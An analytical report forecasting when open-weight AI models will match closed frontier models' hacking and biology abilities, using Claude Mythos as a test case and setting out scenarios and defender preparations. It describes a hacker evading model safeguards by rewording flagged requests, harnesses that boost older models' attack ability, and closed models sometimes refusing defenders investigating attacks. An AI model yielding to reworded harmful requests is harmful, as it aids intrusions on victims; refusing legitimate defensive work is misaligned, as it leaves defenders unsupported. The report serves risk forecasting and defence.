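Suppose a closed model first shows an ability on 1 January, open-weight developers take five months to match it, and they post their weights two weeks after announcing a model. If any of them releases its weights, a model with that ability will be downloadable in mid-June. Raschka's lags already include the two weeks between announcement and release.

Suppose five developers can match the closed model and each has a 50% chance of publishing its weights. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one release is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Even if each has only a 20% chance of publishing, it is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

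A single company's caution therefore changes little. If one of the five developers with a 50% chance decides never to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes falls only from 97% to 94%. For example, Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained with the data solved 90.5% of tasks, while the released version solved 81%. But DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could download that instead.

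A rule that covers every developer matters much more. If one government regulates all five, and there is a 50% chance that it forbids release, the 97% chance of release falls to about 48%, because one decision can stop all of them. A sixth developer in another country, with its own 50% chance of publishing, would raise the figure to 74%.

Developers don't decide independently. Several Chinese companies began publishing the weights of their flagship models in the months after R1, and pressure from investors could make several stop at once. These linked decisions make it more likely that nobody publishes than you would get by multiplying their separate probabilities. However, a refusal to publish often only delays a capability's open release, because slower developers later reach the same level and make their own decisions.

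### Claude Mythos as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about two weeks after accidentally revealing that the model existed, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited access to a few large technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

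Adding AISI's July lag of four to seven months and a two-week publication delay to 7 April gives a range from 21 August to 21 November 2026.

Open-weight models matched Mythos within that range on two of three measures. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in late August. AISI found that K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was the first to match Mythos Preview's June successor, Mythos 5, on simulated networks. But on Barry's broad cyber index, GLM-5.3 matched only closed models from early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview.

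The calculation looks better in hindsight than it would have in April, because AISI didn't publish its estimate until July. AISI also warned that it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat closed models' recent jump. Its 2025 lag of six to ten months would have given a range from late October 2026 to late February 2027, which includes K3.1 Pro but misses GLM-5.3 by about two months.

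Other evidence from July pointed to a later date. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the top American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit-building test run by UK AISI and CAISI, more than twice Kimi K3's score. But Zhipu released GLM-5.3 about a month later. A forecast based only on Kimi K3's score could have put an open-weight Mythos too far in the future, because one developer's weak result is little evidence of what others are about to release.

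### What forecasters expected

Most forecasts made in April predicted dates that were too late. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Chinese open models would have Mythos's abilities within a year and a half. Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) adds that he expected other companies to match Mythos in a few months and Chinese open models to follow a year to a year and a half later. Other companies were also faster than he forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month, and AISI names it alongside Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

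*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put the usual delay between closed and open models at six to 18 months. It predicted that the best open-weight models would fall further behind in general ability, but with less confidence about hacking, because developers can use public data to train models in much of the necessary coding skill. The forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, gave an average date of 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028.

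Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, was closer. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. He presumably knew what Zhipu was training.

| Forecast | Expected date | When GLM-5.3 arrived | When K3.1 Pro arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark in Semafor, April | By October 2027 | About 14 months before the deadline | About 11 months before the deadline |
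| Sentinel, April | 15 December 2026, on average | Three and a half months earlier | Six weeks earlier |
| Interconnects, April | October 2026 to October 2027 | About six weeks before the range | Within the range |
| Tang in ChinaTalk, June | By the end of 2026 | On time | On time |
| Calculation from AISI's July lag | 21 August to 21 November 2026 | Within the range | Within the range |

The forecasters may have had a stricter test in mind than building exploits. "Mythos-level" could mean matching Mythos at hacking or at everything, and a model can reach the two levels months apart. Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable by March 2027, and it counts a match as scoring at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That forecast is easier to score, but it covers general ability and doesn't require the weights to be public.

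Dborin was right to distrust the trend line that projected the general gap would close on 3 December 2026, because open-weight models were still about three months behind on that date.

Predictions of harm are harder to score than predictions of dates. Anthropic warned in April that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe", without saying when or how severe. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) collected these statements to check his claim from earlier in October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start. After he made that claim, companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his view but said he was nervous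 about it.

Those disclosures weaken Lambert's earlier evidence, because the quiet first month was a poor predictor of the second. They don't settle the argument, though, because defenders with closed models also find flaws and Lambert doesn't trace the disclosures to open-weight models.

### Old models with better tools

An ability can also spread without a new release. Attackers usually run a model inside a harness, software that connects it to hacking tools, keeps track of its plan and helps it recover from mistakes. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws and breaking into networks. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 80 and the next model 49. A version of Claude Sonnet scored 13 on its own, but performed about as well as Mythos when the testers gave it an attack harness.

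Booz Allen expects most of the other 17 models to reach Mythos's level within six months, or by about February 2027. If harnesses matter as much as its Sonnet result suggests, some attackers may already have reached that level. SC Media UK quotes a security specialist who likewise found that adding a harness changed test results more than switching models did. The date calculation only estimates when a better model will arrive, so its date will be too late if someone first publishes a harness that gives an older model the same ability.

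Many attacks don't need a frontier model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker was careless enough to edit a résumé on one of the hacked servers. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten violations, and the hacker got past each one by rewording the request. Uren thinks an open-weight model on the hacker's own computer could now automate just as much of the work.

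### Biology has no agreed starting date

Testers can identify when a closed model first completed a particular cyberattack task and check whether an open-weight model has done it since. In biology, developers have mostly announced that they can't rule out a danger, without showing that it exists.

OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. Toner took this as clear enough warning to start preparing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. OpenAI added biological safeguards to GPT-5 that August. Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, the two models are identical except that Fable doesn't respond to prompts about subjects such as security, biology and chemistry.

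These starting points give very different forecasts:

- Counting from GPT-5, the date may have passed in spring 2026, when DeepSeek published V4 Pro, which CAISI judged about as capable overall.
- Counting from Mythos 5, a lag of four to eight months and a two-week delay give a date between October 2026 and February 2027.
- Counting from the first trial in which a model clearly helps novices in a laboratory, there may be no starting date yet, because the trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit.

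The lag is also a guess, because the four to eight months come from general tests, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Developers could lengthen the lag considerably for dangerous biology by leaving it out of the training data, since filtering seems to work better for biology than for hacking. But companies that want to sell models to drug researchers have a reason to keep as much biology in the data as they can.

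Open-weight models will probably match the biological knowledge of mid-2026 closed models by early 2027, though this forecast is much less certain than the one for hacking. Knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon, however.

### Three scenarios for the next ability

AISI's hardest simulated network is a useful test for the next forecast, since neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete it. Suppose a closed model first completes it on 1 December 2026. When an open-weight model could do the same depends on which developers publish their weights and whether governments let them.

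| Scenario | Assumptions | Downloadable from |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers keep releasing | Lag of 4 to 7 months, weights two weeks after announcement | Mid-April to mid-July 2027 |
| Challengers close as they catch up | Developers three months further behind publish instead, after a delay of two weeks to 100 days | Mid-July 2027 to early January 2028 |
| States restrict the top tier | China and the United States hold back the strongest models for a year | Mid-April to mid-July 2028 |

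The extra three months in the second scenario come from the present gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight models. The one-year hold in the third scenario is invented, since no government has proposed one. If only China restricted its developers, the dates would be closer to those in the second scenario.

The first scenario seems most likely through mid-2027, because it needs only one capable developer to keep publishing weights. The earliest evidence for it would be Zhipu and MiniMax posting the weights of GLM-5.4 and M4 by early 2027. Short publication delays would also support it. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that GLM-5.3 was the first case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. That delay lasted two weeks. If such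 delays grow to several months, the first scenario will gradually become the second.

If challengers are moving away from open weights, they should release small or outdated models while they sell their best ones, as Alibaba and Meta did in late 2026. One company doing this isn't enough evidence, so the age of the strongest downloadable model is a better sign. If no downloadable model has improved on K3.1 Pro by the spring while closed models keep advancing, open models will have fallen further behind, whatever the companies promise. FutureSearch (2026) asks whether an open-weight model will lead a major general leaderboard for at least a quarter of 2027. A developer that reaches first place will have its strongest reason yet to withhold its weights.

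The third scenario would probably begin with rules for a few models. Beijing could end automatic export licences for top-ranked models, or arrange what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls "China's Glasswing", presumably early access only for selected organisations. In the United States, a sign would be the government extending its voluntary testing framework to open models. The framework doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

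Restrictions by both countries would delay an ability's open release the most, but they are the hardest to arrange. In essays for Brookings, American and Chinese experts have discussed whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by criminals and terrorists, but a joint limit on releases would go much further. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Inspectors have nothing comparable to look for once someone publishes weights.

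### Time to adapt

Toner, a policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a closed model shows an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), describes the aim of such preparation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of availability.

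Toner argues that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it, but reaching any particular level of ability gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this falling cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A permanent ban on a dangerous level of ability would therefore become more intrusive and less effective.

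Toner suggests using the buffer to teach power grid and hospital operators about coming attacks, build defensive tools with the best closed models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Most of these would also help against threats unrelated to AI.

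After Mythos Preview, the buffer for building exploits was less than five months. That is enough time to find and fix many flaws in a browser that updates every week, but far too little to replace a hospital's old equipment. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Booz Allen's result with Claude Sonnet looks like an early case of the latter.

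This objection is strong against waiting until the announcement to start preparing, but weaker against preparing at all. If a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable machines and the buffer lasts five months, it has to start 13 months before any closed model shows the ability. Toner proposes gaining time by delaying open releases modestly and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Forecasting would probably help more, because a two-week safety delay adds only about a tenth to a five-month buffer, while a good forecast could add a year. Clark gave one basis for such a forecast in April, when he said that Anthropic now expected its next very large model to have hacking abilities like Mythos's without anyone having to draw them out.

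Uren argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. If models that run on consumer hardware are still up to a year behind the frontier, as Epoch found in 2025, that could happen around June 2027 or later. In either case, some defenders will not have enough time to prepare.

### What defenders should do in each scenario

If challengers keep releasing weights, a software company should expect a dangerous closed model's capabilities to be openly available about five months after the model is announced. It should search its own code for vulnerabilities with the best model it can get and shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it. It should also test its defences against the strongest open-weight model in a good harness, because many attackers will use the same setup. A hospital that can't replace a machine in time can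 disconnect it from the internet and practise working without it.

If challengers stop releasing model weights, defenders gain a few months to prepare for the most capable attacks, which they can use for slow work such as replacing old equipment. Attackers who want the newest abilities will have to use models that developers can monitor, although the case of the hacker in Ethiopia shows that monitoring may give little protection. Defenders will depend on the same developers, whose models sometimes refuse to help investigate an attack. Defenders should therefore arrange approved access before an emergency and keep a copy of the best open-weight model already available.

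If states restrict the strongest models, organisations without access may be worse prepared than before, because they can't use those models to check their own systems. Governments would need to give hospitals, utilities and small software projects access to the models, or at least to the flaws they find. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) proposes a "binding readiness clock" for critical infrastructure, which in practice would mean compulsory deadlines. These would suit a restriction of known length, but they should fall well before it ends, since someone could steal or leak the weights at any time, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

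Which scenario comes true matters less for biology. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer got help from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook. Vaccine factories and disease monitoring take years to build, longer than the wait in any of the three scenarios, so governments have no reason to delay building them until they know which scenario is right.
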